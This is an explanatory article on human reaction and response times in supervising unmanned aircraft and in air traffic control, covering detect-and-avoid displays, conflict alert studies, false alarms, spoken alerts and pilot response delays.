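# Human reaction time in the supervision of unmanned systems, and what air traffic control shows about it

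## What supervisory control is and what counts as reaction time

Supervisory control is a way of running automated machines in which a person sets their goals, watches what they do and steps in when needed, instead of steering them continuously. Many unmanned aircraft, or drones, fly this way, with an autopilot holding height and heading while an operator, the person who supervises or pilots the vehicle from a distance, sends it changes of plan. Human reaction time matters because the operator can prevent harm only if a correction takes effect soon enough. The time this takes includes the operator's reaction and the delays added by sensors, radio links, displays and the aircraft itself.

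### From the first sign of trouble to a new flight path

In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues sat twelve active-duty military drone pilots at a simulated control station and sent other aircraft towards their drone. In one scenario, a pilot watched a simulated MQ-9 Reaper on four monitors as it flew level at 12,000 feet. Another aircraft was on a course that would bring it dangerously close to the drone.

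Eight steps separate that situation from a safe one: sensing, downlink, noticing, understanding, deciding, entering the command, uplink and manoeuvre. First, a sensor has to detect the other aircraft. In the simulation it could do so from 80 nautical miles away, but a real sensor may have a much shorter range, and an aircraft that suddenly changes height can become a threat when it is already near. The data then travel down to the control station, where software projects both flight paths forward. If it predicts that the aircraft will pass within 1.2 nautical miles and 900 feet of each other in less than 110 seconds, the display shows a yellow alert. This equipment, called detect and avoid, warns a remote pilot of nearby aircraft, and some versions also suggest or fly an avoiding manoeuvre.

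The pilot must now notice the threat. With no window to look out of, the pilot relies mainly on the traffic display for information about it, as NASA (2016) explained in a white paper on these alerts. In the simulation, the pilot might be busy answering a chat message about fuel or working through a checklist for a faulty system. The pilot must then work out which aircraft is the threat and where it is going, decide whether to turn or change altitude, and, if there is time, ask air traffic control for permission. To enter the command, the pilot drags a heading marker or types a number, then presses "Send". The uplink carries the command to the drone, which still needs time to reach its new heading or altitude.

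The total response time runs from the start of the problem to the vehicle's corrected behaviour. It is compared with the available time, which runs from the same start to the last moment when a correction can still prevent harm.

A long available time does not help if an early step in the response fails. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona. According to the accident record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes files of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the morning's ground check for obstacles took place at about 6:58, and workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The crane operator felt the first impact at 9:49. The second drone left the delivery centre seven minutes later, at 9:56, and hit the crane at about 9:58. Seven minutes is ample time to react for a person who knows that something is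 wrong. The record does not include what Amazon's staff could see on their screens during those minutes, so it does not show whether the problem lay in sensing, noticing or deciding.

### Supervisory control and manual remote control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop the idea of supervisory control, which he named after the way a human supervisor works with a subordinate. The supervisor gives the subordinate goals, constraints and plans, receives reports on progress and difficulties, and leaves the subordinate to do the work. In supervisory control, the subordinate is a machine with sensors and some intelligence. The machine may be nearby or far away, and one person at a command station can supervise several.

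In manual remote control, by contrast, the operator's hand movements steer the vehicle directly and continuously, as with a hobby drone flown by two sticks. This becomes awkward when the signal delay is noticeable. An operator who keeps correcting from an old picture will overshoot, so people make a small move, stop, and wait to see the result. Sheridan recalls that laboratory experiments had exposed the problem by 1965, and that it then showed up vividly on an actual mission, with the lunar lander Surveyor. Supervisory control offered a way around this because the operator sends a goal and the distant machine makes the quick corrections itself.

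In work published in 1967, Sheridan and Ferrell found that supervisory control also helps when there is no transmission delay, because a remote arm sometimes has to react faster than a distant person can, for instance to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. Slow human reactions were therefore one of the reasons for supervisory control from early on.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes supervisory control as a cycle of five functions. The person plans a task, instructs the computer, monitors it for errors, intervenes when the plan is complete or the computer needs help, and learns from the experience. Because contact between person and machine is intermittent, one operator can look after several vehicles, but may be attending to something else when one of them gets into difficulty. The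 operator's response may then have to begin with noticing the problem, whereas an operator under manual control is normally already engaged with the vehicle when trouble starts.

### In the loop and on the loop

Supervised systems differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine may propose an action but needs the person's approval to carry it out, whereas with a human on the loop, it acts unless the person stops it. Mitchell and colleagues call an arrangement of the second kind management by exception.

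In practice, people use "in the loop" more loosely. The draft standard that Fern and colleagues worked from assumed a "pilot-in-the-loop" who could command, intervene in or reject avoiding manoeuvres, although an operator on the loop can also reject a manoeuvre. The researchers used the stricter sense. Their pilots carried out each manoeuvre themselves, and the software at most recommended one.

The distinction determines what happens when the operator responds slowly. If the pilot of the simulated Reaper is still reading a checklist when time runs out, a drone that needs approval flies on towards the other aircraft. A drone that acts by default turns away, and the delay does no harm if the turn is right. The risk is then that the machine is wrong and the person has too little time to find out. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, where each operator managed four simulated armed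 drones, management by exception produced the best results on several measures, but also more cases of a drone destroying a friendly target by mistake.

### Reaction time and response time

In the laboratory, reaction time is the time from a signal to the first response to it. In the simplest test, a person waits for a light or a sound and then presses a button. Francis Galton first took such measurements in the nineteenth century and found values below 190 milliseconds for young people reacting to visual signals, according to Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*. Modern figures are often somewhat longer, partly because computer equipment adds a delay. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, the healthy comparison group had a median reaction time of 250 milliseconds for visual signals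 and 209 milliseconds for sounds.

These figures are for a person who knows that a signal is coming, knows what it will look like and has only one possible response. A supervisor has none of these advantages. A supervisor's response time, measured from an alert or event to a meaningful action, therefore includes the time needed to notice, understand and decide. It runs to seconds or tens of seconds.

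Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), allows a pilot on board 12.5 seconds from when another aircraft comes into view to when the pilot's own aircraft begins to move. Seeing the object takes 0.1 seconds, recognising it as an aircraft takes 1 second, becoming aware of the collision course takes 5 seconds, and deciding to turn left or right takes 4 seconds. The muscular reaction takes 0.4 seconds, and the aircraft takes another 2 seconds to respond. Awareness and decision thus make up nearly three quarters of the total, and the muscular reaction about 3 per cent.

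The FAA took the numbers from a Canadian accident report, which cites the US Naval Aviation Safety Center. They are typical values and don't indicate how much pilots differ. They also apply to a person looking through a windscreen, while a remote operator must also deal with radio links and a command screen. Even so, they show why training someone to press a button faster would save very little time.

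### What an air traffic controller does

Many measured response times for people who supervise aircraft come from air traffic control. A controller is responsible for the aircraft in a block of airspace, called a sector, and keeps them at least a prescribed distance apart. The controller watches their positions on a radar display, looks for paths that will bring them too close together, and speaks to the pilots by radio. When the controller gives a pilot an instruction or permission, called a clearance, the pilot repeats it so that the controller can catch any misunderstanding. This repetition is called the readback. Because the pilots do the flying, one controller can handle many aircraft, and Mitchell and colleagues use the job as an example of supervisory control.

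A conflict alert appears on the controller's display when a computer predicts that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. The alert depends on how recent the radar data is. At the US facilities studied in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), aircraft positions updated every 4.8 seconds near airports and every 12 seconds on the long stretches between them, so a turn that began just after one update could go undetected until the next.

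### Where the clock starts and stops

A response time means little unless its start and end points are stated. Fern and colleagues recorded time stamps for each stage of their pilots' responses to 261 alerts, so they could compute several response times from the same events. The averages below are for a basic display and an advanced one with planning tools and a recommended manoeuvre.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Advanced display | Basic display |
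|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot begins to enter a command | Final command sent | 13 s | 22 s |
| Alert appears | Pilot begins to enter a command | about 19 s (both kinds together) | about 19 s (both kinds together) |
| Alert appears | Pilot begins radio call to controller | 26 s | 32 s |
| Alert appears | Final command sent | 34 s | 42 s |

Someone who wanted a flattering number could find a smaller one still. With the advanced tools built into the main map screen, pilots needed on average only 5.5 seconds from starting to enter a command to sending the first version of it. That is about a sixth of the 34 seconds that passed, across the advanced displays, between the alert and the last command. Fern and colleagues give the name "total response time" to this longer span, but the span leaves out everything before the alert and the aircraft's own manoeuvre after the command. (Their text also puts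 the advantage of the advanced displays at 13.79 seconds, whereas the averages they print differ by 7.79.)

The alert is a doubtful point from which to measure reaction time, because people do not always wait for it. The drone pilots began 7 per cent of their manoeuvres before the alert appeared. Controllers act early far more often. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that, among the aircraft in a conflict that received any response, 67 per cent received it before the alert. When the controller's first response was an instruction to change course and came after the alert, the median delay was about 88 seconds, probably because controllers often wait to see how a situation develops. Such a delay reflects both the controller's speed and a judgement that there was no hurry, so it cannot be compared with times from a study in which people were told to respond at once, even if both papers call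 the measure a response to an alert.

### Why the average misleads

Even when two studies use the same start and end points, they can report different statistics. Response times have a lower limit, since nobody can act before perceiving anything, but they have no comparable upper limit. Even in simple laboratory tasks, most reaction times cluster at the fast end, with a tail of slower ones, and *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* lists distraction, fatigue and loss of attention as possible reasons for the very long values. A mean combines these slow responses with many quick ones, but an accident happens in a single case, which is more likely to be a slow one.

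Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (1992), in *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory*, timed how long controllers in a simulation took to accept a manoeuvre suggested by a computer, from its appearance on the display to the first word of approval. Across 156 responses, the mean was 17.7 seconds, the median 16 and the longest 71. The 90th percentile, the time that 90 of 100 responses did not exceed, was 27 seconds, and the 95th was 30. If a designer allowed only the mean, between a tenth and a half of the responses would be too late, because the mean lies between the median and the 90th percentile. Allowing 30 seconds would be much safer, but a controller who dealt with twenty such messages an hour would still exceed it about once an hour.

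When a response involves several steps, their mean times can be added, but adding their 95th percentiles usually overstates the 95th percentile of the total. Cardosi and colleagues added the average of 10.9 seconds for transmitting an instruction and getting the pilot's correct readback to their mean controller time of 17.7 seconds, for a total of 28.6. The two 95th percentiles, 30 and 22.5 seconds, add up to 52.5, which is too high because a slow controller does not always get a slow pilot. They therefore paired every controller time with every pilot time and took the 95th percentile of the sums, which was 49 seconds, more than 20 seconds above the mean. They advised using 49 seconds as the upper limit under the busy conditions of their simulation. This calculation is valid only if the two delays are independent. If heavy traffic both slows the controller and ties up the radio, long delays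 will coincide more often than the pairing allows for, and 49 seconds will be too short.

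## How quickly air traffic controllers act on a conflict alert

The controllers who needed 17.7 seconds on average in the simulation by Cardosi and colleagues were trying out a tool called the Conflict Resolution Advisory. The FAA was developing it in the early 1990s for its en route centres, which handle aircraft on the long stretches between airports. When there was a conflict alert, the tool displayed a proposed solution in a list on the radar screen, such as a 30-degree right turn for one aircraft or an order to level off at 27,000 feet.

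The designers needed to know how long controllers would take to act because a turn that keeps two aircraft apart if it starts at once may come too late after half a minute. The software therefore had to look for a manoeuvre that would still work after the delay. Controllers had to check each proposal before passing it to the pilot, since the software had no information about thunderstorms or restricted airspace.

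### What the researchers timed

Cardosi's team ran two simulations at the FAA Technical Center in Atlantic City. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) reports the first, which tested an early version of the tool with six controllers. The follow-up later that year used improved software and eight controllers, and produced the 17.7-second figure. All the controllers were fully qualified, came from the Fort Worth centre and worked simulated versions of sectors they knew. Each worked without the assistant who can share a busy sector, and the traffic included emergencies and aircraft without a working radio.

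For each alert in the follow-up, the controllers pressed the microphone key and said whether the alert was genuine. If it was, they read out the call signs of the aircraft and the proposed manoeuvre, then said whether the manoeuvre was acceptable. In the researchers' example, a controller reads out a right turn of thirty degrees for United 123 and adds "yeah, that will work". The measured time runs from the appearance of the proposal to the word "yeah".

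The 17.7 seconds include noticing, reading, understanding and judging, plus some reading aloud that a controller at work would skip. They don't include finding a solution, because the controller was given one manoeuvre to check against the traffic, and could approve it without having to use it. The figure may therefore be too short for a controller who must think of a manoeuvre, and too long for one who saw the conflict coming and may already have a plan when the alert appears. It is a poor estimate of the time between an alert and a controller's own instruction.

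The calculation included only accepted proposals. Controllers accepted 193, but the researchers left out 16 because a display fault had delayed the message. They left out another 21 because the controller had issued the same manoeuvre just before the proposal appeared, or right after it without any sign of having read it. Those 21 were probably among the quickest reactions to a conflict in the experiment, so the remaining 156 make controllers look somewhat slower at dealing with conflicts than they were.

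The tool withdrew a proposal after 24 seconds, unless the conflict had changed and the software had calculated a new proposal. More than a tenth of the approvals began later than that. Controllers complained that 24 seconds was too short, especially with several conflicts on the screen at once.

### Alerts that drew no verdict

The 156 timed approvals account for only 11 per cent of the 1,411 alerts that appeared in about 68 hours of simulated traffic.

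| What happened | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controller accepted the proposal | 193 | 14% |
| Controller rejected the proposal | 65 | 5% |
| Controller reported that the tool offered no manoeuvre | 396 | 28% |
| Controller gave no comment or no verdict | 479 | 34% |
| Controller called the alert a nuisance | 76 | 5% |
| Controller was not in radio contact with the aircraft | 130 | 9% |
| Other, such as a message that vanished too soon | 72 | 5% |

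In 108 of the 479 alerts without a verdict, the controller acknowledged the proposal and moved on, sometimes remarking that they preferred another solution. In the other 371, the controller never mentioned the alert. The recordings do not show how many of these alerts the controllers missed and how many they saw but set aside for something more pressing. The difference matters greatly for safety, because a controller who sets an alert aside still knows about the conflict.

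The 95th percentile of 30 seconds applies only to alerts that ended in an approval. More than a quarter of all alerts passed without any mention, so 30 seconds is not the time within which 95% of all alerts were answered, and no longer time would be either. Designers need a separate estimate of the chance that a controller will not respond at all.

The researchers made the workload heavy because a simulation with normal traffic would have needed far more time and money to produce enough conflicts. Controllers faced about 20 alerts an hour. They rated the traffic at 111 per cent of what they normally saw in those sectors, with individual ratings as high as 150 per cent, and its complexity at 4.1 on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers thought the longest responses would be most common under extreme workload, but neither simulation was large enough to compare response times at different workload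 levels.

### Speed and accuracy

The controllers in the prototype study were faster, at least when they had to respond. In the first week, three controllers could use or ignore the tool. They issued the manoeuvre it proposed only 16 times in 16 hours of testing. They usually resolved the conflict first and looked at the proposal afterwards if they had time. For the second week, Cardosi and colleagues told three other controllers to read out and judge every proposal, as the eight controllers in the follow-up later did.

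| | Prototype, optional use | Prototype, judging required | Follow-up, judging required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Timed responses | 14 | 85 | 156 |
| Mean | 18.4 s | 12.7 s | 17.7 s |
| Median | 16.7 s | 11 s | 16 s |
| 95th percentile | – | 26 s | 30 s |
| Shortest and longest | 2 and 40 s | 4 and 30.5 s | 3 and 71 s |

The 13-second average came with many more errors than the slower follow-up. Controllers in the second week of the prototype study misread or misreported 24 messages. In four cases they said there was no proposal when there was one. The other 20 errors were 16 per cent of the 125 proposals they judged. One controller read a right turn of 40 degrees as a left turn of 30. Controllers gave the wrong call sign eight times, and nobody caught the mistakes. In the follow-up, Cardosi and colleagues counted only five errors in 258 judged proposals, or 2 per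 cent.

Psychologists call this pattern a speed-accuracy trade-off. People who answer sooner have less time to take in the evidence, so they make more mistakes. A designer who planned for 13 seconds would be accepting that controllers misread about one message in six. A controller who misreads a message could send an instruction to the wrong aircraft.

The two simulations do not isolate the effect of the trade-off, because the controllers and the display also changed. In the prototype display, the letter R could mean either a right turn or a manoeuvre for a single aircraft, and the improved version removed this ambiguity. But the researchers attributed only two of the 24 errors to the ambiguity, so removing it probably explains little of the improvement. The errors they counted were mistakes in reading or speaking, and they did not measure how often a controller approved a manoeuvre that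 would have failed.

The tool's design may also have partly caused the slower responses. After the prototype study, the designers raised the delay assumed by the software from 24 to 40 seconds, to cover the controller and the pilot together. Fewer manoeuvres still work after 40 seconds than after 24, so the tool more often had none to propose. Controllers found no proposal for 28 per cent of alerts in the follow-up, against 11 per cent before, although a larger number of uncontrolled aircraft contributed to the rise. People who often find nothing useful in a list have less reason to look again soon. Cardosi and colleagues suspected that the eight controllers, despite their instructions, read the tool's messages when they had time, much as the volunteers had in the first week of the prototype study. The average response times in that week and in the follow-up were almost the same.

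Six of the eight controllers said they would not use the tool in its current form because it was too unreliable. Another said he would never use it because he did not want to look away from two converging aircraft to read a list. The average response was therefore slow partly because the controllers expected to gain little from reading the message.

### Responses in real traffic

Controllers in a simulation respond to alerts because the experiment requires it, but in real operations they often ignore them. Allendoerfer and colleagues listened to voice recordings around 607 conflict alerts at US facilities, looking for any radio call or conversation between controllers that addressed the conflict. They found none for 62 per cent of the alerts at en route centres and 44 per cent of those at facilities handling traffic near airports. In all of these cases, the aircraft stayed at least as far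 apart as the rules require.

Many of the alerts were for aircraft that needed no help. About half of the aircraft in the en route conflicts were on special flights, such as military exercises, whose paths the controllers had often agreed in advance. At the en route centres, 31 per cent of alerts lasted no more than 12 seconds, the time between two radar updates, and near airports 36 per cent lasted 15 seconds or less. The researchers estimated that it would take at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognise an alert, decide what to do and tell the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond, so these shorter alerts must have ended for some other reason. Sometimes the controller had ordered a turn before the alert, but the computer had not yet detected it.

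When controllers responded to a conflict, they usually did so before the alert. In those cases, the median lead was 86 seconds for an instruction to change course, height or speed, and 95 seconds for a traffic advisory, in which the controller tells a pilot where the other aircraft is. More than 90 per cent of the aircraft that received any response got an advisory, while only about a third got an instruction. Controllers evidently thought many conflicts were worth mentioning to pilots but not serious enough to justify moving an aircraft.

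The median delay of 88 seconds between an alert and a first instruction is based on only 23 cases, and controllers can respond faster. In three other cases, the first response after the alert was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict, for instance because the controller used a word such as "immediately" or told the pilot that the turn was for traffic. The median delay in those cases was 4.1 seconds. Three cases are very few, and selecting cases by urgent wording tends to pick out urgent responses, but they do show that some controllers can begin to speak within seconds.

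After a low-altitude alert, which warns that an aircraft is about to descend too close to the ground or an obstacle, controllers took a median of 38 seconds to give a first instruction, less than half the time they took after a conflict alert. In the two cases where their first response was a spoken warning, the median was 3 seconds. The researchers concluded that controllers consider most low-altitude situations more urgent than conflicts.

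The recordings contain no example of the kind of failure that prompted the study. In a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, controllers appeared not to have seen, heard or properly answered an alert. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 with similar findings. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the researchers' wider sample led to a violation of the separation rules. The times come from routine conflicts that ended well, so they may be a poor guide to cases where a controller has overlooked one.

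Allendoerfer and colleagues knew that designers of alert software needed reaction times, and they listed the ones they could measure from their recordings. They did not calculate these times because they had not yet separated the alerts that required a response from those that did not.

### False alarms and the cry-wolf question

Allowing more time for people to respond to conflict alerts also produces more false alarms. The look-ahead time, which is how far into the future the software projects each flight path, has to be long enough for the controller, the pilot and the aircraft to act, or true alerts will come too late. But the further ahead the software projects, the more often it will predict a conflict that never happens, perhaps because one of the aircraft is due to make a turn that is missing from the computer's data.

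The FAA distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts. A false alert arises from faulty tracking, as when one aircraft shows up as two. A nuisance alert may be correct by the software's rules but is of no use to the controller, who may already have dealt with the problem. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful new information. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) used the shares of alerts without a response, 62 and 44 per cent, as estimates of the nuisance rate. This reading depends on hindsight. An alert that makes a controller check two aircraft and decide to leave them alone may have been useful, but a voice recording will not show that.

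Frequent false alarms might make people respond slowly to true ones or stop responding at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues considered it a serious danger in air traffic control, but their evidence came from other fields. In one hospital study they cited, anaesthetists responded to only 3.4 per cent of operating-room alarms.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether false alarms lead controllers to miss true alerts or respond to them late, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came too close together. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. The researchers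 found no link between how many false alerts a facility had and its missed or late responses to true alerts, or its losses of separation. They concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent". Controllers often acted before the alert.

Unreliable alarms may have little effect on controllers because they find conflicts by scanning the radar display and do not depend on the alarms. The result is much less reassuring for anyone who waits for an alarm before looking.

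The analysis is also a limited test of whether false alarms slow controllers, because it compared only five facilities and would have missed any slowing that was equal at all of them. It counted only changes of path as responses, so it left out traffic advisories, the response controllers used most in the voice recordings. It also probably overlaps with the voice study. The FAA group behind that study had given a grant to researchers at Alion Sciences, where Wickens worked, and at New Mexico State University to study conflict alerts with the same data. Because of this probable overlap, the two should not count as independent findings that controllers act early.

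Some alerting systems are far less reliable than this. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed every short-term conflict alert in a block of West African upper airspace from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers checked the 315 alerts and found two valid ones. (The paper puts the false-alarm rate at 99.99 per cent, but 313 out of 315 is 99.4.) In 229 cases there was only one aircraft. The system combined radar with position reports broadcast by the aircraft, and when the two did not match, it treated a single aircraft as two in almost the same place. In another 29 cases it compared two such false positions.

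Controllers contributed to some of the other false alarms. They sometimes closed an aircraft's flight record just before the aircraft left their airspace, to keep their displays manageable. The software then lacked information it needed and could raise an alert even when two aircraft were the required 1,000 feet apart in height.

Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers about the false alarms. Nineteen said that their workload increased, and ten that they became less aware of the traffic situation. Seven said that they suppressed the alarms because there were so many, while the other 19 said that they examined an alarm before acknowledging it. This looks more like the cry-wolf effect, but these are self-reports. Nobody timed the controllers' responses, and the two valid alerts in eleven months would have provided very little data. The researchers recorded no incidents, and they suggest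 that controllers relied on other warnings of conflicts that were earlier and more accurate.

These findings do not support adding a fixed number of seconds to controllers' response times to account for false alarms. Controllers cope with a high rate of false alarms when they have other ways to find conflicts. No one has measured how they would respond to a rare true alert from a system that is nearly always wrong.

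### Spoken alerts and other changes in design

An alert can also slow people down if it does not make clear what is wrong. The air traffic control system used in Ireland and four other European countries gave the same four beeps for three dangers: two aircraft in conflict, an aircraft too low, and an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) compared these beeps with a version in which a computer voice said "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace" twice between two beeps. Thirty-eight Irish controllers heard the existing alert and 39 heard the spoken one.

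The average response time to a conflict alert fell from 5.18 seconds with the beeps to 2.56 with the spoken alert. The gains were smaller for low altitude, from 3.71 to 2.78 seconds, and for restricted airspace, from 3.09 to 2.68. Experience made no significant difference. Response times to the conflict alert also varied much less. Among controllers with more than ten years' experience, the standard deviation dropped from 3.67 to 0.70 seconds, which suggests that the spoken alert helped most by preventing slow responses.

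All these times are much shorter than those of Cardosi and colleagues because the task was much smaller. Each controller looked at a still picture of a radar screen with 18 aircraft, waited for the sound, and marked the aircraft that had caused the alert. The controllers did not have to judge or choose a manoeuvre or speak to a pilot, although the paper describes the results as times for resolving conflicts. The pictures for low altitude and restricted airspace alerts also had a label naming the danger, but the picture for conflict alerts did not. Kearney and colleagues thought this might be one reason the spoken word helped most with conflict alerts.

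The Irish system gives about 90 seconds' warning of a conflict, so the 2.6 seconds saved are about 3 per cent of the time available. This saving is small in a routine case. It could matter more if the beeps led a controller to look for the wrong kind of danger, but the experiment did not measure how much time a controller would lose through such a mistake.

*The Impact of Alerting Designs on Air Traffic Controller's Eye Movement Patterns* (Kearney, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a later experiment in which 26 controllers wore eye trackers while managing moving traffic. A simulated conflict set off either the beeps or the spoken alert. In the next 30 seconds, controllers who heard the word "conflict" fixed their eyes on an average of 44 points, compared with 35 for those who heard the beeps, and their eyes moved faster between points. The paper concludes that spoken alerts reduce response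 time, but it measured eye movements, which do not show when a controller would have acted. Looking at more places may still help a controller find the conflict sooner.

In the same experiment, eight controllers silenced the beeps before turning to the conflict, and said that the noise was annoying and kept them from thinking. Only two silenced the spoken alert. The averages reported for the two groups imply that these were eight of the ten controllers who heard the beeps and two of the sixteen who heard the voice.

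Making an alarm louder or harder to ignore can backfire, particularly when most alarms are unnecessary. Allendoerfer and colleagues recalled a case in the 1990s in which someone at an FAA facility muffled the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. They wanted the FAA to reduce nuisance alerts before making any alerts more noticeable. They also proposed graded alerts, which would start with a small flashing label and become more noticeable as the aircraft drew closer. A controller could silence an alert temporarily, but it would return if the situation got worse. Experiments in other fields had suggested that graded alerts reduce the harm done by false alarms, but the researchers had not tested either idea on controllers.

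Eighteen years later, *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), an FAA-funded guide, described much the same problem. It reported that controllers could not tell the ground system that they had seen a conflict and acted on it, so the system kept warning them. The guide recommends signals that are easy to tell apart and make their urgency clear, and notes that spoken alarms have shortened response times outside aviation. Its figures for how often controllers receive nuisance alerts come from Friedman-Berg and colleagues (2008). To validate their method of designing alarms, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin asked controllers to assess the existing conflict alert, and compared a small expert group's choices for a new wind-shear alarm with those of a larger sample of controllers. This showed what controllers prefer but did not establish how quickly they would respond.

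## How long an instruction takes to change an aircraft's path

Once a controller has chosen a manoeuvre, the pilot has to hear it, repeat it and change the aircraft's course, height or speed. On 4 September 2025, a controller at the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic, told a Ryanair flight to turn right to keep it clear of a Lufthansa flight. The instruction began at 12:11:12 and the pilot's readback at 12:11:15, but the aircraft did not start turning until 12:11:34, 19 seconds after the readback began. Krauth, Gaume and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, reconstructed the exchange from a radio recording and the aircraft's position reports.

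### From the first word to the readback

In 1991, Kim Cardosi and Pamela Boole measured how long radio exchanges took, using voice tapes from US en route centres. Krauth and colleagues report that Cardosi and Boole went through 64 hours of urgent messages and timed the controller's speech, the pause before the reply and the readback separately.

To set the delay in the conflict tool, Cardosi and colleagues used 80 messages in which a controller ordered a manoeuvre to avoid other traffic. Each exchange was timed from the controller's first word to the end of the pilot's correct readback. The mean was 10.85 seconds, the median 9 and the 95th percentile 22.5, with a range of 4 to 40. Some of the slowest exchanges probably include repetitions, because timing continued until the pilot got the message right.

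These calls were about real traffic, so they are better evidence of what happens at work than the controller times from simulations. But only about four of the 80 exchanges were slower than the 95th percentile, so a few additional difficult calls on the tapes could have raised it by several seconds.

### Combining the controller's time with the pilot's

The controller times came from a simulation and the pilot times from recordings of other flights, so nobody had timed a whole sequence from the computer's proposal to the pilot's readback. Adding each of the 156 controller times to each of the 80 pilot times gives 12,480 possible totals for the sequence. The 49-second limit is the 95th percentile of these totals, so an estimated 95 per cent of sequences take 49 seconds or less.

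| | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Mean | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 9 s | 10 s | 17.7 s | 27 s | 30 s |
| Radio exchange with pilot | 5 s | 6 s | 10.9 s | 17 s | 22.5 s |
| Sum of the two rows above | 14 s | 16 s | 28.6 s | 44 s | 52.5 s |
| All possible pairs | 16.5 s | 18 s | 28.6 s | 41 s | 49 s |

Adding the two delays' percentiles understates the quick totals and overstates the slow ones. If the delays are independent, both exceed their 95th percentiles only one time in 400. At a cruising speed of, say, 480 knots, an airliner flies 3.8 nautical miles in the mean time of 28.6 seconds and 6.5 in 49 seconds.

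The mean total delay would be 28.6 seconds whether or not the two delays were related, but the spread depends on their correlation. The standard deviation is 8.65 seconds for the controller times and 5.91 seconds for the pilot times. For independent delays the variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √(8.65² + 5.91²), or about 10.5 seconds. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 12.7 seconds.

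Heavy traffic could lengthen both delays. But a controller who notices a conflict late may speak more urgently, and the pilot may then act faster. The two sets of data can't show how the delays are related, because none of the 80 pilots was answering any of the 156 controllers.

If the slowest controller times always coincided with the slowest pilot times, the percentiles would add, and the 95th percentile would be 52.5 seconds, only 3.5 seconds more than the estimate for independent delays. The small samples create similar uncertainty, since Cardosi and colleagues could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the 95th percentile was no more than 54 seconds.

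The calculation also leaves out any wait between the two measurements. The controller's measured time ended at the first word of approval, and the pilot's began at the first word of the instruction. At work, a controller who has decided on a turn may have to wait for someone else to finish talking on the frequency, and this wait is longest when the sector is busy.

Cardosi and colleagues thought settings other than 49 seconds could be reasonable. They wanted the 40 seconds recommended after the prototype study to count heavily in the choice, because the traffic in the follow-up study was close to a worst case.

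### From the readback to the turn

The 49 seconds end with the readback. Cardosi and colleagues assumed that the pilot would have started to move the controls by then, whether or not the pilot on the radio was the one flying. They based this on conversations with experts and a small informal study. In one place they said the delay ends with the pilot's first control input, and in another they said it ends when the aircraft begins to manoeuvre.

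In an airliner, several seconds can pass between the pilot's action and a visible change in the aircraft's path. The pilot often sets a new heading or altitude on the autopilot. The aircraft then has to bank and begin turning, or start to climb or descend, and the movement has to grow large enough to show in its position reports. A controller watching the radar display, or a computer predicting a conflict, can respond only to the change shown in those reports.

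In *Characterization of Response Times based on Voice Communication and Traffic Surveillance Data*, Lutz, Chatterji and Idris (2022) measured the time from the end of a controller's instruction to the first sign of the ordered manoeuvre in the aircraft's track. They wanted a baseline from crewed aircraft to compare with remotely piloted ones. They used 600 transmissions from a full day of recordings on one Los Angeles approach frequency, and counted a change of 2.5 degrees in heading, 100 feet in altitude or 2.5 knots in speed as the first sign.

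Pilots took an average of 0.64 seconds to begin their readbacks in a separate set of 257 instructions from three other frequencies. The first visible change took much longer, averaging 16.7 seconds for both heading and altitude and 25.5 seconds for speed. The altitude average was above the 75th percentile of 15 seconds, so a minority of very late starts must have raised it.

If a readback lasts five seconds, about 11 of the 16.7 seconds remain between the end of the readback and the first visible turn, after allowing for the short pause before the readback. The pilot may not be responsible for all of this apparently large gap in the 1992 calculation. Lutz and colleagues searched the tracks in steps of five seconds, which would delay detection by 2.5 seconds on average. The aircraft also needs a few seconds to bank and turn through 2.5 degrees. The figure from Cardosi and colleagues may therefore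 be roughly right for when the pilot touches the controls, but it is still too short for when the aircraft changes its path.

Adding these 11 seconds to the mean of 28.6 gives about 40 seconds from when the proposal appears on the controller's screen to a visible turn. This is a rough estimate, since it combines data from a simulation, tapes from 1991 and one day at Los Angeles.

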